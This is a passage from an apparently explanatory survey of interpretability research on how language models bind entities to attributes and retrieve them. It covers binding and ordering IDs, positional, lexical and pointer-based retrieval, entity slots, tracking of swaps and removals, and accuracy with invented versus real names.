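The method scored only 0.47 with IDs from a task in which the attributes were short biographies. A biography spans many tokens, and the researchers changed the activations of only the first. Their method assumes that one known token holds both the attribute and its ID, which is also less reliable for names split into several fragments.

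Feng and Steinhardt tested models from two families, LLaMA and Pythia. Exchanging IDs had the expected effect in most tasks and in the larger models of both families, and it worked better as the models got bigger. Feng later used the binding subspace to build propositional probes, which read statements such as "Alice lives in France" from a model's activations.

### A question format that works differently

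Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in a task where they gave a model a list of options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review, and asked for the letter that fitted the review. LLaMA 30B could not handle this unusual order, so they used Tulu 13B, which was trained further to follow instructions.

The researchers then compared this list with one in which the letters were swapped. They took the activations at "ative", the end of "Negative", and at the space after it from one prompt and put them into the other. The model's answers switched almost completely to match the prompt the activations came from. Under the binding-ID account, the answers should not have changed, because both prompts have the same word in the same pair. The activations at "ative" must therefore have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*.

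The process seems to be different again in multiple-choice questions, which usually put the question before the options. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B to predict the answers to school science questions. At the line break after the last option, a probe of the middle layers could already predict which option the model would choose. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the options, this probe still predicted the position of the chosen option but not its new letter. Just before the answer, probes of the late layers predicted the letter instead.

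These models therefore seem to select an option by position, such as "the third option", and attach its letter later. This does not contradict the result for Tulu, which received the options before the question. The two studies suggest that how a model binds depends partly on what information it already has when it processes the items. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the models also appear to track each option by its place in the list.

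### A code for the order of mention

Place in a list is also central to the next study. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, asked what a binding ID encodes. Their prompts described the contents of seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ended with "Box Z contains the". They recorded the activations at the box's letter in this final phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

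In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction arranged the boxes by the order in which the text mentioned them, regardless of their letters. Dai and colleagues call this an *ordering ID*. They found similar directions in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the model uses this code by moving the activation for the first box along the direction in equal steps. In one prompt, the boxes contained coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. With no change, the model answered that the first box, Box Z, contained the coffee. After each of six successive steps, it answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", repeating the map and skipping the coat. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the code being continuous, with each place in the order covering a range of values, so that a step of fixed size can stay within one range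 or jump over another.

They obtained similar results with steering vectors taken from the data:

x* = x + α Bᵀ s

Here x is the activation for the first box, and B projects activations onto the ordering subspace. The vector s is the average difference, within that subspace, between the activations for boxes mentioned at a chosen later place and those for boxes mentioned first. The factor α sets the strength of the change. For example, adding the vector for the fourth place raised the fourth item's score.

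Order of mention is easy to confuse with distance from the start of the text, because the third box normally appears later than the second. Dai and colleagues separated the two by adding filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which moved every box to a later token without changing the order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. In another test, they repeated a clause about an earlier box so that boxes with different places in the order were at the same token position, and the order was still visible.

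### How an order code can serve as an abstract ID

In the binding-ID account, an ID is "abstract" in that it doesn't depend on the particular person or country, which is also true of a number for the order of mention. In a simple list where each entity has one attribute, the two descriptions are interchangeable because the third pair has the third ID on either account.

The finding that IDs do not depend on position does not rule out a code for order, because Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent positions only after the model had computed the activations. If the model records "first" or "second" as it reads, that record is part of the activation and stays the same when the apparent position changes. The sentence with "respectively" also fits an order code, since its first name goes with its first country.

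Work on other models and tasks has found similar results. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. It found that Llama 3 70B uses codes that mark a character or container as the first or second of its kind. The activations at the word for the drink contain copies of the codes for the character and the container, linking the drink to both. Assouel and colleagues found a comparable index in models that process images, where it marks an object's location instead of its place in a text.

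Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", to which the answer is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens instead of words, with a new pairing each time. They defined each ID by whether the entity came from the first or the second pair, and estimated the ID vectors on half of the entities. Swapping the IDs of entities in the other half reversed the network's answer every time. This showed that the network had learned a code for the pair's position that also worked for entities not used to estimate it.

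Li and Webb then varied the training data. Exchanging the IDs reversed the answer in only 23% of cases when the vocabulary had five tokens, but in all or nearly all cases when it was larger. The figure also fell to 44% when each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute and the researchers reversed these roles in the test. A network made only of MLP layers, without any attention, also reached 100%. This suggests that the variety of the data matters more than the design of the network. It could also explain why language models develop such codes, since their training text contains so many different pairings that memorising them would help little with the next one. But these were small networks trained on a single artificial task, and large models may learn differently.

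Ordering IDs and binding IDs do not match completely. Dai and colleagues wrote texts that mention things together, such as "the bell and Box F are scattered around", without saying that the bell is in the box. The order codes of the bell and the box still corresponded almost as well as before. If binding required only matching codes, the model would treat the bell as the contents of Box F. The model must presumably use something else to register whether the text states a relation. Dai and colleagues also measured activations only in the final query, where the model is already retrieving the answer. They inferred from the model's answers that the binding ID had changed, and did not observe how the model assigns the ID while it reads the list.

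### Several facts about one person

Tovashky has a profession as well as a home city, and a single number for her place in the text cannot distinguish the two. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, extended the account to such cases and to the activations in the description itself. In one of their texts, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They gave every city two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, both counted in order of introduction. Berlin is (2, 2) because Jose is the second person and residence is the second relation.

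In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, a linear method could predict both numbers from the activations at the cities. When the researchers plotted these activations along the two main directions, the cities formed a grid, with people along one side and relations along the other. They then moved the activation for a city such as Berlin across this plane and asked the model about it. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the activation lay in Berlin's cell, and it fell smoothly with distance from that cell. Disturbing the activations within the plane lowered the model's accuracy considerably, while doing so in a random plane had little or no effect.

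The relation number follows the order in which the text first introduces each relation. The grid largely kept its form when the researchers shuffled or left out facts about the later people. The code also reflects meaning, since relations with similar meanings, such as two ways of saying that somebody has a job, had similar coordinates.

The grid also carries over from one subject to another. A method fitted to texts about cities predicted the numbers less well in texts about occupations, but its predictions improved once the researchers corrected for the average shift between the two sets of activations. If this shift is roughly the same for every cell, it would leave the differences between IDs unchanged. That would fit Feng and Steinhardt's finding that ID differences from one task work in another.

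The texts were all artificial, though a language model wrote some of them with instructions to sound more natural. In a collection of real documents, the researchers could find the signal when a passage resembled their training examples. The names were also single tokens, so the grid, like the earlier results, doesn't cover names like Tovashky.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that much of the early evidence for an order code comes from prompts with only two or three pairs. In lists of 20, they found that the code is precise for the first and last entries but imprecise in the middle, where models rely more on two other retrieval mechanisms.

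## How the model finds the property again

Once a model has linked Lyon to Tovashky, it still has to find the word "Lyon" again when asked about her home city. It does this through attention, with a query at the last token of the question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models use queries that describe a position in the list of people, the name "Tovashky", and the answer itself.

### Three routes to an answer

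In the tennis prompt, the three mechanisms would work as follows:

- *Positional* retrieval follows the order of mention. "Tovashky" in the question leads to "the first person in the text", and from there to the first city.
- *Lexical* retrieval follows the queried word. The model looks for a token that carries the information "belongs with Tovashky" and finds "Lyon".
- *Reflexive* retrieval follows a pointer that leads directly to the token with the answer.

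Reflexive retrieval could answer some questions that lexical retrieval can't. In "Tim loves tea", "tea" comes after "Tim", so the activations at "Tim" cannot contain "tea". If the question is "Who loves tea?", a search for a name that carries the information "tea" finds nothing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that "Tim" produces a pointer to itself, which the model copies to "tea" as it reads the sentence. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea", carries it to the last token and follows it back to "Tim".

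In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same word, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used. The researchers therefore designed pairs of prompts in which the mechanisms would give different answers after patching. This is one of the pairs:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
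| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on both prompts, then copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first. They did this at the last layer where that token holds the directions for finding the answer but not yet the answer itself. The model then had to apply directions from the second prompt to the text of the first:

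| Directions in the copied activations | Answer the model should now give |
|---|---|
| Positional: go to group 2 | jam |
| Lexical: find what belongs with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive: go to the token "pie" | pie |
| None that the model uses | tea |

The patch might have carried over a finished answer, because "pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt. To rule this out, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which doesn't occur in the first. The patched model did not answer "cod". It did when they patched one layer later, so the model has no general block against words that are missing from the prompt. The activations at the earlier layer must therefore have contained a pointer rather than a finished answer. When the pointer's target was missing, the model used position instead.

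Blocking attention in Gemma 2 2B gave further evidence for the two routes. When the answer came first in its group, as in "Who loves tea?", the model had to move the pointer from the queried word's earlier mention to its mention in the question. Blocking that step in the middle layers reduced accuracy to 6%. When lexical retrieval was available, accuracy was still 90% even with attention blocked from the queried word to every item in the list. This makes sense because lexical retrieval needs only the word itself from the question.

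### Where position stops working

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how much the order code's imprecision in the middle of long lists affects the answers. In Gemma 2 2B, position almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last of 20 groups, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one that position pointed to, so the model still represented the place in the list, but only roughly. The lexical and reflexive signals each favoured a single group.

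Which of these two takes over in the middle depends on the answer's position in its group. If the answer comes last, as "Lyon" does in the sentence about Tovashky, the model mostly uses lexical retrieval. If it comes first, as "Tovashky" does when the question is "Who lives in Lyon?", the model mostly uses the pointer. If it is in the middle of a three-part group, such as "rock" in a sentence about John playing rock music on the piano, the model uses both.

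The same pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival, but ran the full set of ten only on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. All ten tasks used fixed templates and familiar words. Rewording the sentences in two of the tasks did not change the result.

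The number of competing groups matters more than the length of the text in explaining the difficulty in the middle of the list. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler to the length of the longest, the pattern changed little. But with 10,000 tokens of filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, lexical retrieval weakened and position became even less precise, especially in the first half of the list. They suggest that this may explain the "lost-in-the-middle" effect, in which models overlook information far from either end of a long text.

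### A formula for the mixture

To test whether the three mechanisms together are enough to explain the answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of the answer in group i:

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · 1{i = l} + w_ref(r) · 1{i = r}

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on group p, and its width σ(p) varies with the place in the list. 1{i = l} equals 1 for group l and 0 for all others, and the last term works the same way for group r. The weights w set the strength of each mechanism. For a list of 20, the formula has 44 numbers to fit.

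The researchers patched Gemma 2 2B 150 times for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, and fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations. On combinations not used for fitting, the average similarity between the formula's probabilities and the model's was 0.95, where 1 means identical probabilities and 0 means no overlap. This is the "95% agreement" in the paper's abstract, and it isn't the percentage of answers the formula predicted correctly. Qwen2.5 7B and a second task gave similar results, between 0.92 and 0.95.

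A formula that used only position scored between 0.69 and 0.84 when it spread the probability across the groups in a bell curve. When it put all the probability on one group, it scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely, so much of that failure comes from the all-or-nothing form. Lexical retrieval and the pointer still add a lot, and which one matters depends on the order of the words. Leaving out lexical retrieval hardly changed the score when the answer came first in its group, but reduced it to 0.75 when the answer came last. Leaving out the pointer reduced the score when the answer came first and hardly changed it when the answer came last.

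The formula is also a simplification, because a sum of separate terms cannot reproduce interactions between the mechanisms. In the patched models, the lexical signal became stronger when it pointed close to the position signal and weaker when it pointed close to the pointer's target. These interactions probably matter little in everyday prompts, where the mechanisms agree. When the researchers made position agree with either of the other two mechanisms, the model consistently gave the answer that position and the other mechanism agreed on.

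### Separating order from word identity

If position and word identity are separate signals, they should occupy separate parts of the queries and keys. Lee and colleagues developed a way to find these parts, which they call *contrastive covariance*. They used prompts with nine objects in nine lettered boxes and a question such as which box the jam is in. The query came from the last token and the keys came from the box letters. For order, they calculated

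ΔC = E[q kᵀ | same place] − E[q kᵀ | different place]

The product q kᵀ is a table with one entry for each pair of query and key dimensions. E is the average of this table over many prompts, taken once for the box whose place in the list matches that of the queried object and once for the other boxes. Subtracting one average from the other removes what they share, so ΔC describes how queries and keys interact when their places match. A standard decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of ΔC. For word identity, the researchers compared each prompt with a copy in which another object, such as a pen, replaced the jam and the order stayed the same.

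In the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B that most often found the correct box, order took up two or three dimensions and word identity took up nine or ten. The researchers swapped these components between the key of the correct box and the key of another box chosen at random. Swapping either component moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random components of the same size had almost no effect. These results support the distinction between positional and lexical retrieval with a different method, and locate both inside single attention heads.

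Attention scores are sums, so the method also splits each score into a part due to order, a part due to word identity and a remainder. In one head, word identity contributed more than order, and the order part gave some weight to a wrong box. Part of the score remained unexplained. Lee and colleagues did not look for reflexive pointers, and their method finds only features that the researcher already knows how to contrast.

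### Finding the prompts where an explanation holds

An explanation that fits half of all prompts could be partly right for every prompt, or right for some prompts and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to tell these cases apart and applied it to the positional account. They gave Gemma 2 2B lists of ten groups, such as people filling containers with drinks, and kept only the prompts it answered correctly. For each pair of prompts, they patched activations from each prompt into the other and checked whether both answers changed as the positional account predicts. If so, they connected the two prompts in a graph. They then searched for large sets of prompts in which at least 98% of the pairs were connected.

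Only 24% of all pairs were connected, but the search found a large, consistent set, made up mostly of questions about the first three groups and the last one. Questions about groups four to nine made up most of the rest. The method thus found the weakness in the middle of the list without being set up to look for position effects.

Li and colleagues next tried to predict which new prompts would fit the positional account. Patching gave the predicted answer 90% of the time when they chose prompts by the queried group's place in the list, and 98% of the time when they chose them by sparse autoencoder latents from the model's activations. Place in the list is therefore a good guide to whether the model relies on position, but the activations contain further information. If someone wants to use a binding code to monitor a model, checking the activations could show when the code is reliable.

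Longer lists also lead to more wrong answers, at least in smaller models. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list of entities, each with a one-word task, followed by distracting text and a question about one of them. They recorded the list length at which a model's accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and its accuracy with a single pair. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, this length ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models built with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones.

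Size did not help in every family. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs as they grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. OLMo 2 stayed at 16 pairs through each stage of its training to follow instructions. The test measured only the answers, so it can't show which retrieval mechanism fails first.

### Slots for the current and the previous entity

So far, each token has held information about a single entity. Some questions involve two entities, such as whether Tovashky and her coach have conflicting temperaments. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) examined whether one token can hold information about several people. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight story characters, with four sentences per character. The sentences implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They recorded activations in a middle layer of Qwen3-32B at the full stop of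 every sentence.

An ordinary probe looks for a trait in the same form everywhere. But "Alice is tall" might take one form while the text is about Alice and another once it has moved on to Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a probe with several classifiers, called *slots*, and a router for each character that decides how much weight each slot gets at a given token:

p(e, t) = softmax( Σ α(e, t, k) · z(k, t) )

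Here z(k, t) contains slot k's scores for the 15 traits at token t, and α(e, t, k) is the weight the router for character e assigns to that slot. The sum runs over all the slots, and the softmax turns the result into probabilities for the traits of character e. The probe learned what each slot should represent only by being trained to predict, at every full stop, the traits of all the characters introduced so far.

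After training, one of the probe's slots read the trait of the character being described, and another read the trait of the character just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the *current-entity* and *prior-entity* slots. The probe was almost perfect for the current character and good for the previous one. It was much worse for earlier characters, except the first, whose trait remained readable for a long time. Accuracy across all characters and tokens was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. The classifier weights of the two main slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model represents "this character is patient" and "the previous character was patient" in largely unrelated directions. The probe also found both slots in Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

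This makes probe results harder to interpret. In the prompt about Tovashky, the activations at "Porto" may contain information about both the coach and the player. A probe could correctly detect "tennis player" there, but a researcher could easily attribute that property to the wrong woman.

### A copy that the model can read but mostly ignores

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses the prior-entity slot. One prompt listed Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine, each with a trait, and asked who came after Alice. A second version swapped Alice and Carol, which changed the correct answer from Bob to David. The researchers copied only the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second version into the first. These sentences were the same in both versions, but the copied activations recorded Carol as the character before Bob and Alice as the one before David. The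 model's preference shifted from "Bob" towards "David", so it uses the slot for questions about order.

The model also uses the slot to compare neighbouring characters. In a list where Alice is tall and Bob is cool, the researchers steered the activations at "cool" towards "the previous character is uncool". The model became more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits, and steering the opposite way made it less likely. The effect appeared when they steered the input to the MLPs but not when they changed the attention keys and values. The MLPs therefore seem to make the comparison, at the token where both traits are available.

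Direct factual questions gave a different result. To find the name of the tall character, the model could use Bob's sentence, where the prior-entity slot holds both "Alice" and "tall". The researchers patched in activations from a prompt in which Alice and Carol had swapped traits. Patching Alice's and Carol's own sentences changed the answer, but patching the sentences after them did not. The result was the same when they asked whether the list contained any tall character.

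This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the original information in Alice's sentence remained intact and the model could have used that instead of the altered copy. A test of whether the model needs the original has to put two people's facts on the same word.

### Two people, one word

Bogdan and Lindsey did this with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The first sentence doesn't specify what Alice prepares or what Bob consumes until the word "food", so the model has to record both facts there or just after. The models had to complete a statement such as "Alice is the one who consumes" with the right word, in this case "drinks". There were 400 such prompts, and guessing between the two words would give 50% accuracy.

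Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed most consistently. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and several larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, often answered incorrectly. Even a score of 75% would not be a pass, because a model could reach it by recording one of the two facts on each word and guessing the other.

Two control versions show that grammar and vocabulary were not the main problem. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food". They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets them record one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

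The experiment examined only the answers of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so how they solve the problem is still unknown. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the models may combine each person and verb into a single vector, use slots to keep the two pairs apart, or spread the two facts over neighbouring tokens. The models had to answer immediately, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning first can restate the sentence as two simpler ones, which removes the difficulty.

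### Facts that change during the text

A prompt can change a property after stating it. Suppose the prompt adds that Tovashky and her coach have exchanged homes. The sentence about Tovashky still contains "Lyon", but the correct answer is now "Porto". A model could update its record of who lives where as soon as it reads about the exchange, or it could keep the original links, note the exchange, and apply it when a question arrives.

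Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied this choice with boxes. In their main example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then gives an instruction to swap the items of Box S and Box R and asks what Box R contains. The correct answer is "sock". In terms of binding IDs, applying the swap at the time of the question amounts to a small substitution:

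ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for every other pair

Here i and j are the IDs of the two swapped boxes. A question about Box R starts with ID 0, the substitution changes this to ID 1, and the model retrieves the sock, which has had ID 1 from the start. None of the original links needs to change.

The researchers traced the information by patching one token and layer at a time in Gemma 2 9B. The object's identity went directly from its original mention, "sock", to the end of the prompt in the later layers, while information about the boxes went through the swap instruction and the question. Patching the full stop after the instruction had only a limited effect, mainly on the box in the question. If the model had rewritten its whole record after the swap, this patch should have changed the answers about all the boxes. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for every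 box. The results were similar with five boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap.

### The attention heads behind a swap

Oh and Demberg next looked for the attention heads that do this work. They started from the heads with the most direct influence on the answer and worked backwards, at each stage looking for the heads that supplied the previous group. This gave five groups, which they interpret as follows, in the order in which information flows:

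1. *Binding anchors* record which box is which.
2. *Swap position transmitters* pass on information about the swap.
3. *Position updaters* use this information to attend to the box whose place now counts.
4. *Dereferencers*, at the colon before the answer, collect the updated place.
5. *Answer retrievers* attend to the object at that place and raise its score.

To check whether these heads are enough, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with that head's average output. The table gives the share of prompts on which the correct object scored highest. The last column shows the result for the same number of randomly chosen heads.

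| Model | Heads kept | Full model | Selected heads only | Random heads only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Guessing among three objects gives an accuracy of about 0.33, so the random heads barely helped. The selected heads account for most of the models' accuracy, though not all of it in three of the four models. In Gemma 2 9B, the final selection kept no binding anchors, perhaps because the residual stream already contained their information.

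The names of the groups come from earlier research on boxes without swaps. The evidence is clearest for the dereferencers. In one experiment, the researchers took a prompt with the same arrangement but different objects, where the answer was "egg". They copied only these heads' attention pattern, meaning the positions each head attends to, into the original run. This raised the score of "egg" by only 0.26. They then copied the attention pattern from a prompt with the order of the boxes reversed, so that the answer came first in the list. This raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original list, by 6.79. The dereferencers therefore pass on a position rather than an object, much like the positional retrieval in lists without changes.

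How the dereferencers find that place varies between models. In Gemma 2 9B, changing either the ID in the query or the IDs in the keys moved attention to the other box and object. Changing both almost restored the original attention, as expected if the head compares the query's ID with the keys' IDs. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern much more weakly. In the two Llama models, changing the keys had a clear effect, changing the query had little, and the two changes did not cancel out. It is reasonable to think the models share a strategy but implement it differently, though it is unclear from the Llama results what the query contributes.

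### What goes wrong when a fact is removed

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, reached a similar conclusion from longer texts in which objects are put into, removed from or moved between seven boxes. They trained probes on the last token before the answer in CodeLlama 13B. For objects mentioned in the prompt, the probes predicted whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was 50%). Probes that predicted which box held an object stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). The model thus collects the information it needs about one box when it reaches the question, and does not seem to keep a complete, current inventory at that token. If the model worked through the changes one by one, earlier states of the box would appear in earlier layers, but they did not.

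This shortcut works for adding an object, which uses much the same mechanism as the original description, but removal is more fragile. Tang and colleagues found that the model puts a kind of "removed" tag on the object's token, which makes the object less likely to appear in the answer. Erasing this tag from the activations at the object made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The tag therefore marks the object as removed without specifying which box it was removed from.

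If this is right, the model should make predictable mistakes when the same object matters in two places. The researchers wrote 300 prompts for each of three such cases. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Case | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt says to remove a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the prompt removes one | 56% | 27% |
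| The prompt removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two cases, which supports the explanation. For the peach, it worked in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures and half of Llama's, which were few, probably because the model must also account for the order of the two instructions. All these models had to answer without writing down intermediate steps. The experiments used only objects and boxes, but a model with such a tag might make a similar error in a text about people. For example, if Tovashky and her sister both live in Lyon and Tovashky moves away, the model might no longer give "Lyon" as the sister's home.

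## Whether unfamiliar names are handled as well as familiar ones

Most experiments on binding and retrieval used familiar single-token words, such as the common nouns Ravulapalli and colleagues drew from a pool of 47. Whether the results carry over to invented names depends on what the model uses the name for.

### Two hypotheses

On one view, the model treats a name as an arbitrary symbol. It only has to recognise "Tovashky" when the name appears again, and any existing associations with the name make no difference. Binding IDs fit this view because they do not depend on who is in the pair. On the other view, the model uses its existing associations with a name. It may connect "tennis" with Serena Williams more easily than with a stranger, or her name may have a more distinctive vector that attention locates more reliably.

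Replacing real names with invented ones can separate the two views. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, measure the result as a *knowledge advantage gap*:

KA = P_R − P_S

Here P_R is a model's performance with real names and P_S its performance on the same task with synthetic ones. Without the relevant facts in the prompt, both hypotheses predict a large gap, because a model can't know where an invented person was born. The predictions differ once the prompt supplies the facts:

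| Change to the prompt | If names are symbols | If associations matter |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names replace real ones | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |
| Real names stay, but the facts about them change | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls, and some wrong answers repeat the old facts |
| The replaced names were very common rather than rare | No difference | Accuracy falls further |

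Gu and colleagues wrote more than 6,000 encyclopedia-style documents in two versions, one with real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Models had to answer questions that combine facts from several documents, and to navigate between pages by following links. They did better with the real names, and access to the documents reduced this gap but did not close it. This favours the explanation that models benefit from associations with familiar names, although these tasks involve much more than binding. A model that knows how Toronto is connected to other places can choose better links, even if it reads each page equally well in both versions.

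### The same document with real and invented names

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) gave the model the whole text. They took the introductions of 100 documents on famous topics, mostly from Wikipedia, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then marked every person, place, organisation, date and number, and generated ten versions of each document with all of these replaced. They used rules to keep the new versions coherent. Events had to stay in the same order, and if 14 casualties consisted of 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up. They checked by web search that the invented names did not exist, and toned down phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which would have pointed to the original person.

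One question is how many years passed between two invented events, the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the founding of a stability council in 1949. The answer is 11, but OLMo 3 7B Instruct answered 9.

The table shows accuracy on all questions, then the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions whose answer changes with the replacements. "Lookup" questions ask for something the document states outright. "Reasoning" questions require a calculation, a comparison of dates or another inference.

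| Model | Real version | Invented version | Fall on lookup | Fall on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 89.1% | 86.3% | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 9.3 | 8.1 |
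| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | 6.0 | 7.8 |

The drop on reasoning questions was statistically significant for all nine models. On lookup questions, which come closest to a pure test of binding, it was significant for six. The 15.7% in the paper's abstract is the largest drop for any one model and question type, and comes from OLMo 3 7B Instruct on inference questions.

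More reasoning did not remove the gap between real and invented entities. OLMo 3 7B Think, which writes out its reasoning, outscored the Instruct version by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real entities and by 12.6 points on those about invented ones. GPT-OSS 20B's gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points at medium, a difference within the margin of error.

### Where the gap comes from

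The full replacement changes numbers and dates as well as names. To separate these effects, Tighidet and colleagues tested three models on 400 questions whose answers stay the same in every version. Replacing only the names reduced accuracy by 3.8 points in OLMo 3 7B Instruct, 1.3 in OLMo 3 7B Think and 1.7 in Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, and only the first drop was statistically significant. Replacing only the numbers and dates reduced the Qwen model's accuracy by 4.5 points. Unfamiliar names therefore account for only part of the gap, and in some models perhaps a small part.

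Memory could also raise accuracy on the real documents without helping the model to read them. A model that misreads a passage about the Apollo programme may still recall the right date. Tighidet and colleagues checked for this by counting how often a wrong answer about an invented version matched the original, real-world answer. On reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the errors did. The test is somewhat weak because the invented names no longer prompt the model to recall anything. But when the researchers kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, the rate was still between 2.0% and 3.2% in four models. So recalling the answer probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Familiar material may instead help with intermediate steps, such as working out which of two organisations is larger.

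When a text mixes real and invented entities, it may contradict what the model learned in training, for example by giving a real person the wrong birthplace or employer. In six of seven models, accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% of the entities were replaced, and was 0.4 to 0.9 points higher when all of them were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9% at 80% replacement and 92.3% at 100%. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, accuracy should be lowest at full replacement. The differences are too small to be conclusive, but they fit the idea that a familiar name with altered facts can be harder for a model than an unknown one.

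The prediction that documents with more common names would show a larger fall had less support. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often each document's names occurred in the training data of OLMo 3 7B Think. The correlation between name frequency and the size of the fall was slightly negative (−0.10) and indistinguishable from zero. However, all of the documents were about famous topics, so the comparison includes few rare names.

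### Training that produces symbols

Li and Webb looked for the kind of training that leads a network to treat tokens as symbols. Besides the binding task described earlier, they trained small networks on sequences that follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. The network received one complete example, such as "tok13 tok49 tok49", and then two new tokens that began a second sequence, which it had to complete in the same pattern.

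To test for an abstract code, they estimated the average difference between the activations for the two patterns and added it to a new sequence. If the network relied on an abstract code for the pattern, its answer should switch to the one that the other pattern requires. The share of answers that switched depended heavily on the variety of the training data:

| What varied in training | Little variety | Much variety |
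|---|---|---|
| Distinct training sequences | 200: about 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Tokens that always had the same role | All: about 0% | None: 98% |

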